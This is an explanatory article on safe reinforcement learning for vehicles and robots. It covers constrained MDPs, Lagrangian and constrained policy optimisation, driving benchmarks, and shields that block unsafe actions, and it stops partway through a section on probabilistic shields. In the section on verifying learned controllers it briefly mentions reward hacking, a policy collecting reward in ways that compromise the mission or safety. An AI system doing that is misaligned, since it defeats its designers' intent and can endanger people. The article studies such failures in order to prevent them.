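# Safe learning in vehicles and robots: improving a learned controller by search within safety constraints

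## What does it mean for a vehicle or robot to learn safely?

A vehicle or robot learns safely if its behaviour improves with experience while the harm it does, or risks doing, stays within a limit that people have set beforehand. Control engineers study this problem as learning-based control, and computer scientists study it as safe reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the latter as learning policies that do well on average where it also matters to keep performance reasonable or to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" means that safety may be required during training, during deployment, or both. A warehouse robot that topples forty shelves in training and none afterwards has learned safely if only deployment counts, but not if training counts too.

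### Learning by trial and error

The standard description of the machine's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). The state is whatever about the present situation matters for what happens next: for a car, its own position and speed and those of the traffic around it. The action is what the controller can choose, such as braking or changing lane. The transition model gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward r(s, a) is a number for how well that step served the task. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A policy, π for short, is the rule by which a controller chooses an action in each state. Its score is the reward that accumulates under it, on average over all the ways a run could go:

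J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. J(π) is the mission utility, a single number that measures progress, deliveries or whatever else the machine is meant to do.

A computer that has the transition model can calculate a good policy, or search ahead at each step by simulating many possible futures, as tree search does. Reinforcement learning often starts without a model. The controller takes an action, its sensors record what follows, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher reward. This cycle repeats many times. The controller must sometimes explore, which means trying actions that look worse than the one it currently prefers, because otherwise it would collect no data on whether they are in fact better. The simplest form of exploration,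 epsilon-greedy, replaces the preferred action with a random one in a small fraction of steps. García and Fernández observe that most exploration methods don't take into account the risk of the actions they try, so a random choice is as likely to steer a car into a barrier as to brake lightly.

Take a car behind a slow lorry on a two-lane road, with three manoeuvres to choose from. The numbers are invented.

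| Manoeuvre | Mission utility | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 0 |
| Wait for a clear gap | 4 | 0.001 |
| Overtake at once | 6 | 0.01 |

The safety limit is a collision probability of 0.002 per encounter with a lorry.

The policy with the highest mission utility is to overtake at once. An engineer could discourage this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each collision. With a penalty of 200 points, overtaking at once scores 6 − 0.01 × 200 = 4 and waiting scores 4 − 0.001 × 200 = 3.8, so the car still overtakes at once. With a penalty of 300 points, the scores are 3 and 3.7, so the car waits. But the engineer can't tell from the size of the penalty what collision rate will result. Many safety researchers therefore use a separate cost that rises when something unsafe happens and has its own limit.

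Averages also hide rare disasters. García and Fernández reproduce a small example in which two policies earn 311 and 310 on average, leaving out a small term that both share. The first policy can earn as little as 44, while the second never earns less than 310.

### Why a learned controller resists verification

A learned controller, which engineers also call a learning-enabled component, is a controller whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience. It can handle any stage between the sensors and the wheels. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, list perception, localisation, planning and control, and mention designs in which one network handles every stage. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. A network takes a 360 by 200 pixel image and estimates how far the nose wheel is from the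 centreline. The network has on the order of 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

With ordinary control code, a reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines that implement it and test each branch. None of the network's two million parameters corresponds to a requirement, so an engineer can't read them to find out whether the network ever reports "left of centre" when the aircraft is right of centre. Asaadi and colleagues add two failures that a code review would not catch either. One is dataset shift, when the machine operates in conditions unlike its training data. The other is reward hacking, when a policy collects its reward in a way that compromises the mission or safety.

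Testing provides useful but limited evidence of safety. Showing with 95% confidence that a manoeuvre's collision probability is below 0.002 takes about 1,500 independent, collision-free trials under the conditions of later use. If further training changes the policy, the trials must be repeated. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) argues more generally that safety-critical neural controllers need guarantees that empirical testing alone cannot provide.

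The alternative is a proof that covers every input in some range. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that this problem is NP-complete, which means that the worst-case running time of every known method grows very rapidly with the size of the network, and puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. Verifiers now attempt networks well beyond that limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe tasks on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But those tasks only involve determining whether small changes to the pixels, sometimes to a single pixel, can change the label, which falls far short of determining whether a car will hit anything.

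The competition's control tasks come closer but have a different gap. One concerns a taxiing aircraft and replaces the camera with a second network that generates images from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variation in the surroundings. A proof therefore covers only the images that this network can generate. Another requires a proof that a quadrotor controller is stable, with a small neural network modelling the quadrotor's real motion. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scale and the narrow range of properties that engineers can express among the obstacles. Engineers can easily specify that an output must stay within certain bounds, but nobody knows how to express "overtake only when the road is clear" as a formal statement about pixels. Partly for this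 reason, they often leave the learned controller unproved and add a shield, a component that checks each chosen action against a model and blocks or replaces unsafe ones.

### Three meanings of "safe"

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety requirements into levels that differ considerably in strictness, although all of them are called "safety".

The loosest definition of safety limits the average cost. If c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps, a policy is safe when E[c₀ + c₁ + …] ≤ d, where d is the safety limit. A Markov decision process (MDP) with such a limit is called a constrained MDP (CMDP), a very common format in reinforcement learning. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) class this as a relaxed notion of safety, since it replaces a strict guarantee with one about the long run or the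 average. Suppose the limit is an average of two seconds per trip spent too close to the vehicle ahead. A policy that tailgates for two seconds on every trip meets the limit, and so does one that tailgates for 100 seconds on one trip in fifty and never on the others. A single bad trip is therefore not enough to violate the limit, and it takes many trips to find out whether a policy's average exceeds d.

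A stricter reading limits the probability that anything unsafe happens during a run: Pr(harm at some step) ≤ δ. When the only cost is 1 for a collision, and a collision ends the run, this probability equals the average undiscounted cost, so the lorry's 0.002 fits both readings. The definition of a run still matters. A trip with three waits for a gap and three overtakes has a collision probability of about 0.003, which exceeds a limit of 0.002 per trip but not one of 0.002 per lorry. Brunke and colleagues define their probabilistic level for each step, which makes the difference even larger. A controller that is safe with probability 0.999 at each of 1,000 independent steps completes the whole run without harm only 37% of the time.

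A limit δ on the probability of failure over a whole run is hard to handle directly. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the usual workaround, which is to add up the probabilities of failure at each step and keep the sum under δ. The sum is never smaller than the true probability of at least one failure, so any error makes the constraint stricter than necessary.

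The strictest definition of safe learning allows no harm at all, under stated assumptions. The constraint must hold at every step and for every disturbance within a given bound. Schoellig and colleagues stress that some states that are harmless now lead unavoidably to harm, so avoiding harm at each instant is not enough. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h, 20 metres from a stationary lorry, needs 48 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², so it will collide unless it can swerve. Control engineers therefore work with the safe set, the states from which some sequence of actions keeps the machine out of harm indefinitely.

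In the lorry example, only staying behind passes this test, with a utility of 1. Wachi and colleagues remark that stricter constraints usually mean lower reward, and here the utility drops from 4 to 1. Even the collision probability of 0 depends on assumptions, for instance that the lorry never brakes harder than the model allows. If it does, the guarantee no longer applies.

### When and where the learning happens

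All three readings can apply to the finished policy alone or to every trial during learning. A car whose final policy is well within the limit can still exceed it while learning. At first it might pick among its three manoeuvres at random, which gives a collision probability of (0 + 0.001 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.0037, nearly twice the limit. Learning the risks from collisions would also mean crashing several times, since in 500 immediate overtakes one would expect five crashes if the risk is 0.01 and at most one if it is 0.001.

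Wachi and colleagues tabulate which of these demands each algorithm provably meets. Some methods guarantee safety both during and after training, others only once learning has converged. Several of the best-known methods, including constrained policy optimisation, have no formal safety guarantee in the table at either stage. A reader therefore can't tell from the label "safe" alone whether an algorithm's safety is guaranteed, or at which stage.

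What a violation means also depends on where the trials take place. In a simulator, collisions do no physical damage, and the learner can crash ten thousand times using only computing time. A simulated violation means that the policy would break the limit on the road, if the simulator is accurate. However, *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) warns that sensor noise and unfamiliar traffic can undo safety guarantees established in training. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) think that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures every complex situation.

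A controller can also learn through offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed record of earlier driving by people or an older controller. Wachi and colleagues point out that this training poses no risk in itself, because the learner never acts. Any violations in the record happened under other policies, so the new policy's violations can at first only be estimated. The estimate is least reliable for actions that rarely appear in the record. For example, if no recorded driver ever overtook immediately, the data contain no direct evidence of what happens when one does.

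When a controller learns on the machine itself, violating a safety constraint can bend a robot arm or injure a cyclist. The great advantage of learning this way is that the data come directly from the real world, and companies that build self-driving cars do use data from their vehicles on the road to tune their software. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses two accidents with such vehicles. In both, the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the probable cause more to a lack of adequate safety measures than to technical failures. In one, it blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture", which a constraint in the learning algorithm would not have fixed.

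### Origins in control theory and machine learning

Control engineers worked with machines whose behavior was uncertain long before anyone trained a neural network to steer. Adaptive control adjusts its estimates of unknown quantities, such as the mass of a payload, while the machine runs, but engineers must already know the form of the equations. Robust control uses one controller designed to handle every disturbance up to a given size. Model predictive control plans a short sequence of commands, applies the first and plans again. Its robust version surrounds the planned path with a tube wide enough for every error the engineers allow for, and keeps the whole tube within the constraints. These methods provide the strictest kind of safety, but Brunke and colleagues note that preparing for the worst case usually gives poor performance, since a large allowance for error makes the tube wide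 and leaves little room to move. Engineers began using learning in control largely to narrow the tube with data.

Reinforcement learning began with few assumptions and no safety guarantee. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), García and Fernández asked how a learner in a dangerous environment can avoid, or at least minimise, damage from its own exploration. They tested an algorithm on tasks that included car parking and helicopter hovering. Their 2015 survey divided the field into methods that change what the learner optimises and methods that change how it explores, for instance by using a teacher's advice. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues included safe exploration in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They observed that a bad action in an Atari game loses some points, while a robot helicopter may fly into the ground. Programmers can hard-code the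 helicopter to climb whenever it gets too low, which works as long as few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. For a power grid or a search-and-rescue robot, there may be too many possible failures to list. One of their proposals was to let the machine explore freely within a region where even the worst action is recoverable, which requires knowing the region's boundaries in advance. For example, a quadcopter could explore while flying high enough for a person or another policy to rescue it.

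## How is a safety limit written into the learning problem?

A designer can write a safety limit into the learning problem by keeping two scores for every policy, one for the task and one for harm. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the solution is the policy π with the highest mission utility J(π) among all policies that satisfy

C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

Later costs count for less here, as later rewards do. A designer can add more costs, each with its own limit, such as one for collisions and another for brake wear. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. They assume throughout that at least one policy meets every limit, since otherwise the problem has no solution.

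### Solving the lorry example

The limit for the car behind the lorry is a collision probability of 0.002 per encounter. Always overtaking at once has a probability of 0.01, which exceeds the limit, and always waiting for a clear gap has a probability of 0.001, which is half the limit. A policy may also choose between actions at random. If the car overtakes at once with probability p and otherwise waits for a gap, its collision probability is 0.001 + 0.009p, which reaches the limit at p = 1/9. Its expected utility is then about 4.22, compared with 4 for always waiting. Overtaking at once with probability 1/5 and otherwise staying behind also meets the limit, but its expected utility is only 2.

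So the best policy under the limit overtakes at once in one encounter out of nine, chosen at random. Kushwaha and colleagues mention randomisation in connection with several constraints, but the lorry problem needs it with only one. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives a general bound on the randomness needed. With M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. The lorry problem has one constraint, and its solution uses one extra action.

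It is odd to call this policy safe, because the car occasionally picks, at random and regardless of traffic, a manoeuvre that carries five times the permitted risk. The CMDP allows this because its limit applies to the average risk. An engineer who finds this unacceptable can require a policy without randomness, which in this example always waits and loses 0.22 of utility.

For small problems with a known transition model, a computer can find the exact answer by linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of discounted time that the machine spends in each state taking each action. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. Further equations ensure that the machine enters each state as often as the transition model implies. For the lorry, the unknowns are the probabilities of the three manoeuvres,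 and the solution is 0, 8/9 and 1/9. A real car has far too many states for this, and its designers don't know the transition model exactly, so they have to approximate the answer by learning.

### Why a fixed penalty misses the limit

One shortcut is to return to a single score and subtract a penalty λ per unit of collision probability. Overtaking at once then scores 6 − 0.01λ, waiting scores 4 − 0.001λ and staying behind scores 1. Waiting scores the same as overtaking at once when λ = 2/0.009, or about 222, and the same as staying behind when λ = 3,000.

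| Penalty λ | Manoeuvre with the highest score | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 222 | Overtake at once | 0.01 |
| 222 to 3,000 | Wait for a clear gap | 0.001 |
| Above 3,000 | Stay behind | 0 |

The collision probability jumps from 0.01 to 0.001, skipping 0.002. At exactly 222.2, overtaking at once and waiting have the same score, and so does every mixture of the two, so the score gives no reason to overtake at once one time in nine rather than one time in two. A more practical problem is that an engineer needs the collision probabilities to calculate the thresholds 222 and 3,000, and the car has yet to learn those probabilities.

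The multiplier, 222, is the utility that the car would gain per unit of extra permitted risk. Kushwaha and colleagues describe such a multiplier as the price of a constraint. If the limit rose from 0.002 to 0.003, the best policy would overtake at once in two out of every nine encounters and earn 4.44, a gain of 0.22 for 0.001 of extra risk.

### Letting the penalty adjust itself

The Lagrangian method treats the penalty as something to learn along with the policy. It starts from the function

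L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

which is the utility minus a charge for exceeding the limit, or plus a credit for staying below it. For any fixed λ, the highest value of L over all policies is at least as large as the best utility within the limit. For the lorry it is 4.4 at λ = 200 and 4.3 at λ = 300, and it is lowest at λ = 222.2, where it equals 4.22, the true optimum. The method therefore looks for the policy that maximises L and the penalty that minimises this maximum. It alternates between the two:

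1. The machine runs its current policy for a batch of trips and records the rewards and costs.
2. The algorithm improves the policy using the penalised reward r − λc, as if there were no constraint.
3. It compares the average cost with the limit and changes the penalty to λ + α(C(π) − d), or to zero if that is negative. The step size α determines how fast the penalty moves.

The penalty rises while the car's risk is above the limit and falls while it is below. A planner can use the same adjustable penalty inside a tree search.

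The lorry example shows why the result oscillates. Suppose the step size α is 10,000, the penalty is 220 and the car finds the best manoeuvre for the current penalty in every round. At 220 the car overtakes at once and exceeds the limit by 0.008, so the penalty rises by 80 to 300. The car then waits, which puts it 0.001 below the limit, so the penalty falls by 10 per round. After eight rounds of waiting, the penalty is back at 220 and the car overtakes at once again. The car has overtaken at once in one round out of nine, which is exactly the optimal mixture, but no single round used that mixture. An engineer who stops training and installs the latest policy will usually get a car that always waits, and occasionally one that always overtakes at once. With a smaller step size, the penalty swings less but the policy still switches.

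Neural policies usually change more gradually, and many algorithms give them a small reward for randomness, so some penalty does produce a cost equal to the limit. Oscillation then comes from delay instead. The penalty keeps growing as long as the cost is above the limit. By the time the policy has responded and the cost is back at the limit, the penalty is higher than necessary and the car becomes too cautious. The penalty then has to fall for a while before the policy responds, and the cost overshoots again.

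Control engineers know this pattern from heating systems and autopilots. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel pointed out that the usual penalty update is integral control, in which the correction depends on the accumulated error. They added the other two terms of a standard PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. The proportional term depends on how far the cost currently exceeds the limit, so it disappears as soon as the excess does. The derivative term grows when the cost is rising, so it raises the penalty before the car reaches the limit. Both terms damp the oscillation of a policy that changes gradually, but neither would help in the lorry example with its three fixed choices, because no penalty value there singles out the right mixture.

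### Constrained policy optimisation

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted every policy during training, not just the last, to come close to meeting the limit. Their algorithm, CPO, checks the limit at each policy update instead of using a penalty that adapts over many rounds.

The difficulty is that nobody knows what a new policy will cost until the machine has tried it. CPO estimates the cost from trips made with the current policy π. For each action, the cost advantage A(s, a) is the expected future cost of taking action a in state s and then following π, minus the expected future cost of following π from the start. A positive value means that the action is riskier than what the machine usually does there. The algorithm then accepts only new policies π′ for which

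C(π) + E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d,

where the states s come from trips with the old policy and the actions a from the new one. Among these, it chooses the policy with the highest estimated utility.

The estimate may be wrong for a new policy, because a car that overtakes more often will meet traffic in places and at speeds that the old trips did not include. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes estimates of this kind as first-order approximations, which have the right value and slope at the current policy but may be wrong further away. CPO therefore also limits the size of each update. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, may be at most δ. The policies within this limit form the trust region.

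Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost then satisfies

C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. The theorem permits a violation and bounds its size. That bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the extra term is about 1.4. If the cost is 1 for a collision that ends the trip, C(π′) can never exceed 1, so the bound is useless. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update, which provably keeps every policy within the limit if the first one is. They don't use it in practice because its steps would be too small.

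A computer can't solve even the looser problem exactly for a policy with thousands of parameters. *TRC* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which replaces utility and cost with straight-line approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. The errors from these approximations add to the one in the theorem. According to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), they make CPO need extra steps to recover from violations, which don't always work well. The guarantee therefore depends on the starting policy meeting the limit, the estimates from the recorded trips being accurate, and the computer solving each update exactly. When a large network is trained, the last two conditions hold only approximately.

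### Limits on something other than the average

The limits described so far restrict the expected cost, and both tailgating policies from the earlier example can meet such a limit. Some other kinds of limit allow one policy but not the other.

| Limit | Two seconds on every trip | 100 seconds on one trip in fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 2 seconds | Meets it | Meets it |
| More than 2 seconds on at most 5% of trips | Meets it | Meets it (2% of trips) |
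| Average of at most 2 seconds over the worst 5% of trips | Meets it | Breaks it (40 seconds) |
| Never too close at any step | Breaks it | Breaks it |

The second row is a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a bad outcome but not its severity. The occasional tailgater would still meet it even if it tailgated for 1,000 seconds on its one bad trip. Assigning a cost of 1 to a failure turns a limit on its probability into an ordinary CMDP, but Kushwaha and colleagues note that the expected cost is then the *discounted* probability of failure. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions per second, a crash ten seconds into a trip counts as only 0.37 of a crash, so a policy can meet the discounted limit by crashing late.

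The third row limits the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share of outcomes. The worst 5% of the occasional tailgater's trips are the 2% with 100 seconds and another 3% with none, so they average the 40 seconds in the table. *TRC* presents a trust-region method for such limits, which are most useful when harm varies in severity. If the only possible harm is a single collision with probability 0.002, the average over the worst 5% of encounters is 0.002/0.05 = 0.04, so a limit of 0.04 on that average restricts the car no more than the original limit of 0.002.

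The last row is a limit that applies in every state and at every step. Some quantities need a limit this strict. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's motor torque, where exceeding the maximum once can cause irreversible damage. A milder version limits the expected future cost separately in each state, so a car can't offset reckless driving in the rain with extra care on dry days.

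Some of these limits imply others. A policy that never incurs any cost satisfies all of them. If the average over the worst 5% of trips is at most 2 seconds, the overall average is also at most 2 seconds, and at most 5% of trips exceed 2 seconds. The reverse does not hold, as the table shows. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares seven common formulations and identifies two general ones. Each of the others either transforms exactly into one of these two or has a conservative approximation in that form, so any policy that solves the approximation also meets the original limit.

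### From Safety Gym to driving

By 2019, researchers had several algorithms for CMDPs but few common tests. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, then introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a simple robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding obstacles. The layout of the obstacles changes from episode to episode, and the robot incurs a cost at each step on which it enters a hazard or hits something. The baseline experiments allowed an average cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. Algorithms without a constraint earned high rewards but incurred high costs. The Lagrangian versions came close to the limit. Despite its theorem, CPO mostly failed to meet the limit, and Ray and colleagues attributed this to approximation errors.

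More recent driving experiments show a similar ranking. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) simulated a junction without traffic lights where a car had to turn left, go straight or turn right among up to ten other vehicles. They trained each algorithm five times for 10,000 episodes and tested it on 500 episodes per task. The reward included 100 points for arriving and −50 for a collision. The cost rose when a short-term prediction of all vehicles' motion showed the car overlapping another vehicle, with both enlarged by 20 to 50%. The limit of 0.05 applied to this cost, so it does not mean a 5% collision rate.

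Most of the algorithms build on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method that rewards some randomness. The table shows averages over the three tasks.

| Method | Collision rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.9% | −2.8 |
| SAC, no cost limit | 15.2% | 22.5 |
| SAC with a fixed penalty for driving close to others | 13.7% | 16.4 |
| SAC with the Lagrangian method | 12.6% | 20.4 |
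| Leng and colleagues' method | 1.6% | 71.1 |

The Lagrangian method made only a small difference, well within the variation that Leng and colleagues report for each method. CPO did worse than training with no limit. This may be partly because CPO needs new trips from the current policy for every update, while SAC reuses old ones, and all the algorithms had the same number of episodes.

The new method's result in the last row is partly due to a better network for interpreting the surrounding traffic, which the other methods in the table lack. The method also has a safety mechanism that combines a Lagrangian penalty with a step that corrects risky actions before the car carries them out. When Leng and colleagues tested the parts separately at this junction, the better network alone reduced collisions from 15.2% to 4.3%, a larger reduction than the safety mechanism alone achieved (to 7.6%).

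*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group, repeated the comparison in the same type of simulated junction. The Lagrangian method reduced the share of trips that ended in a collision or a traffic violation from 21.1% to 12.4%, but the share in which the car ran out of time rose from 3.5% to 13.1%, and the average return fell from 61.1 to 28.1. The car reached its destination on roughly 75% of trips with or without the limit, so the limit replaced crashes with standing still. This is safer, although a car that stops in the middle of a junction creates other risks. On left turns in denser traffic than in training, the Lagrangian policy's violation rate was 23.1%.

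### Learning the limit by breaking it

A more basic problem with these methods is that the controller learns where the limit is by exceeding it. In the lorry example, the Lagrangian penalty rises only after the car has crashed too often.

In *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared collisions during training on a long simulated route with junctions, a roundabout and a stretch of motorway. Over 2,000 episodes, plain SAC had 556 collisions on average, SAC with the Lagrangian method had 454, and their own method, which predicts risks with a learned model of the traffic, had 284. But on one left-turn task in heavy traffic, the Lagrangian version had more collisions during training than plain SAC, 132 against 110 in 1,000 episodes. Hu and colleagues explain that such methods rarely reach zero collisions because collisions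 become rarer as the policy improves, so the learner has less data on what causes them.

One reply is that the crashes happen in a simulator. Hu and colleagues say they simulated emergencies because staging them on real roads would be too dangerous. This answers the objection for training before deployment, to the extent that the simulator is accurate, but not for a machine that must keep learning after it leaves the simulator.

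Another approach is to define the cost so that breaking the limit does no harm. Leng and colleagues base the cost on predicted overlaps between vehicles modelled as larger than they are, so the car can incur it without touching anything. Near misses also give the car far more data to learn from than crashes do. However, the designer must then work out how many near misses correspond to an acceptable number of collisions. In Leng and colleagues' results, the collision rate could be above 10% even with a limit on predicted overlaps.

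A designer can also approach the limit from the safe side. If the lorry example starts with a penalty of 3,100 instead of 220, the car first stays behind the lorry, then waits for gaps, and only after about 280 rounds overtakes without waiting. But the penalty keeps falling as long as the car's risk is below the limit, so the car eventually breaks the limit. CPO can also start from a safe policy, and its updates are meant to stop at the limit, but its estimates of the risk are not accurate enough to ensure that they do.

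I find the objection decisive for a limit of zero on a real machine, where a single violation is already too many.

 For such limits, Kushwaha and colleagues observe, designers often leave enforcement to a shield or another mechanism outside the learning algorithm.

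## How does a shield block unsafe actions, and what can it guarantee?

A shield sits between the learned controller and the motors and lets an action through only if the machine can still avoid harm afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) brought this idea into reinforcement learning. The shield checks only the controller's actions, so it works the same way whether they were chosen by a neural network or selected at random.

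### Solving a game against the surroundings

The designer of a classical shield supplies a safety rule and a model. Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logical formulas. G p means p holds at every step from now on, and X p means p holds at the next step. "Never hit the wall" becomes G(not crashed). A rule can also span several steps, as in their example of a hot-water tank whose inflow valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. That rule takes a formula with several X's.

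The model can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it must include everything the real surroundings can do. For the tank, it contains only the limits on flow, which are 1 to 2 litres per second in while the valve is open and 0 to 1 litres per second out. These limits are enough to show that the valve must not open when the 100-litre tank holds more than 93 litres, since up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again.

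To build the shield, a computer treats control as a game. The machine picks an action, the surroundings respond in any way the model allows, and the machine loses if it ever breaks the rule. The computer then works backwards from the losing states:

1. It removes every state that breaks the rule.
2. It removes every state in which each available action could lead, after some response of the surroundings, to a state it has already removed.
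3. It repeats step 2 until no more states drop out.

The remaining states are the safe set, which game theorists call the winning region. In each, at least one action keeps the machine inside the set whatever the surroundings do. The shield allows every such action and blocks all others. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computation takes time proportional to the size of the model.

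### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot has d free cells between itself and a wall, and its speed v can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step it changes its speed by at most 1, then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. It crashes if that number is greater than the number of free cells left. If it brakes as hard as it can from speed v, it moves v−1 cells, then v−2, and so on down to 0, so it needs v(v−1)/2 free cells to stop.

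| Speed v | Free cells needed to stop | States that the computer removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 1 | d = 0 (round 1) |
| 3 | 3 | d = 0 and d = 1 (round 1), d = 2 (round 2) |

The backward search finds these numbers without the formula. In round 1 it removes the states in which even the hardest braking causes an immediate crash. The state d = 2, v = 3 remains, because the robot can brake to speed 2 and move 2 cells without hitting anything. But it would then be right at the wall with speed 2, a state the search removed in round 1. Keeping speed 3 would cause an immediate crash. The search therefore removes d = 2, v = 3 in round 2. It finds nothing more to remove in round 3 and ends.

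Now suppose the robot is at d = 5 with speed 2, and the learned controller selects acceleration. The robot would move 3 cells and end up at d = 2, v = 3. It could avoid a crash on the next step by braking, but it would crash on the step after that whatever it did. The shield therefore blocks the acceleration, which a check that looked only one step ahead would have allowed. Keeping speed 2 leads to d = 3, v = 2, which is in the safe set, so the shield allows it.

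The surroundings have no moves in this version of the game. Suppose instead that the floor may be icy, so a moving robot sometimes slides one cell too far. It then needs 2 free cells to stop from speed 2, and 5 to stop from speed 3. It needs 9 free cells to accelerate from speed 2 to speed 3, compared with 6 on a dry floor. The shield requires the extra distance at every step, even if the robot slides only once in a thousand steps.

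### Correcting an action or offering a list

A post-shield replaces the controller's chosen action if it is unsafe. At d = 5, v = 2, it would receive "accelerate" and might send "keep speed" to the motors instead. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the controller submit a ranking of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, which in the example are "brake" and "keep speed".

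Both designs permit the same actions and so give the same guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the choice between them is mostly practical. A post-shield works with any controller because it overwrites the output. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms do.

With either design, the engineers have to leave the shield on after training, because a controller that has always had a shield may never have learned to avoid the wall. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions even if the designer subtracts reward for each blocked action.

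### What the classical guarantee assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield guarantees correctness and minimal interference. Correctness means that the machine never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, however badly the controller behaves. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, that action has some probability of leading to a violation. A designer who wants the shield to block fewer actions must therefore supply a more precise model.

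The shield is correct only if the machine starts in the safe set, the shield reads the state correctly, and the model covers everything the surroundings can do. If the surroundings do something that the model excludes, the game counts it as a win for the machine, because nobody can plan against events they have ruled out. The proof therefore no longer applies once such an event occurs. For example, a wall robot whose model assumes a dry floor can crash on ice even if its shield works as designed.

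In one simulation, a small car with eight distance sensors learned to drive around a block. Building the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. However, the safety rule covered only walls, which don't move.

Other road users make the model much larger because each added vehicle multiplies the number of states. Designers can leave out whatever does not affect safety, such as the destination. Könighofer and colleagues report shields for models with billions of states but expect that real applications may need far more. These models also divide the world into a finite number of states and actions, so continuous steering and braking commands require safety filters instead.

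### Shields that allow some risk

A classical shield would only allow the car to stay behind the slow lorry, because it blocks any action that could lead to a collision, even with a probability of 0.001. In many real settings every action carries some risk, so no classical shield exists.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore built shields on models with probabilities. For each action a in the current state, a computer calculates val(a), the probability of harm if the machine takes a now and the safest possible action at every later step. The shield allows a if

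δ · val(a) ≤ val(safest action),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5 an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The comparison is relative because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed threshold would leave the machine with no action at all.

If the safest action carries no risk, the relative test makes the shield block every action with any risk, for any δ above 0, because a multiple of zero is still zero. Behind the lorry, the shield would be as strict as a classical shield. An additive version avoids this by comparing the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio.

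The calculation usually covers a limited number of steps, because over an unlimited time the probability of an accident is often 1 whatever the machine does, and errors in the model accumulate with each added step. Jansen and colleagues used ten steps in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. They first learned from observation how the ghosts move, and treated collisions with different ghosts as independent. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the learning player won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. In the largest, with four ghosts, it won none either way, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding it.

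### Why the local test does not bound the total risk

When the shield tests an action, it assumes that the machine will take the safest action at every later step. But the machine doesn't have to, because the shield repeats the test at the next step.

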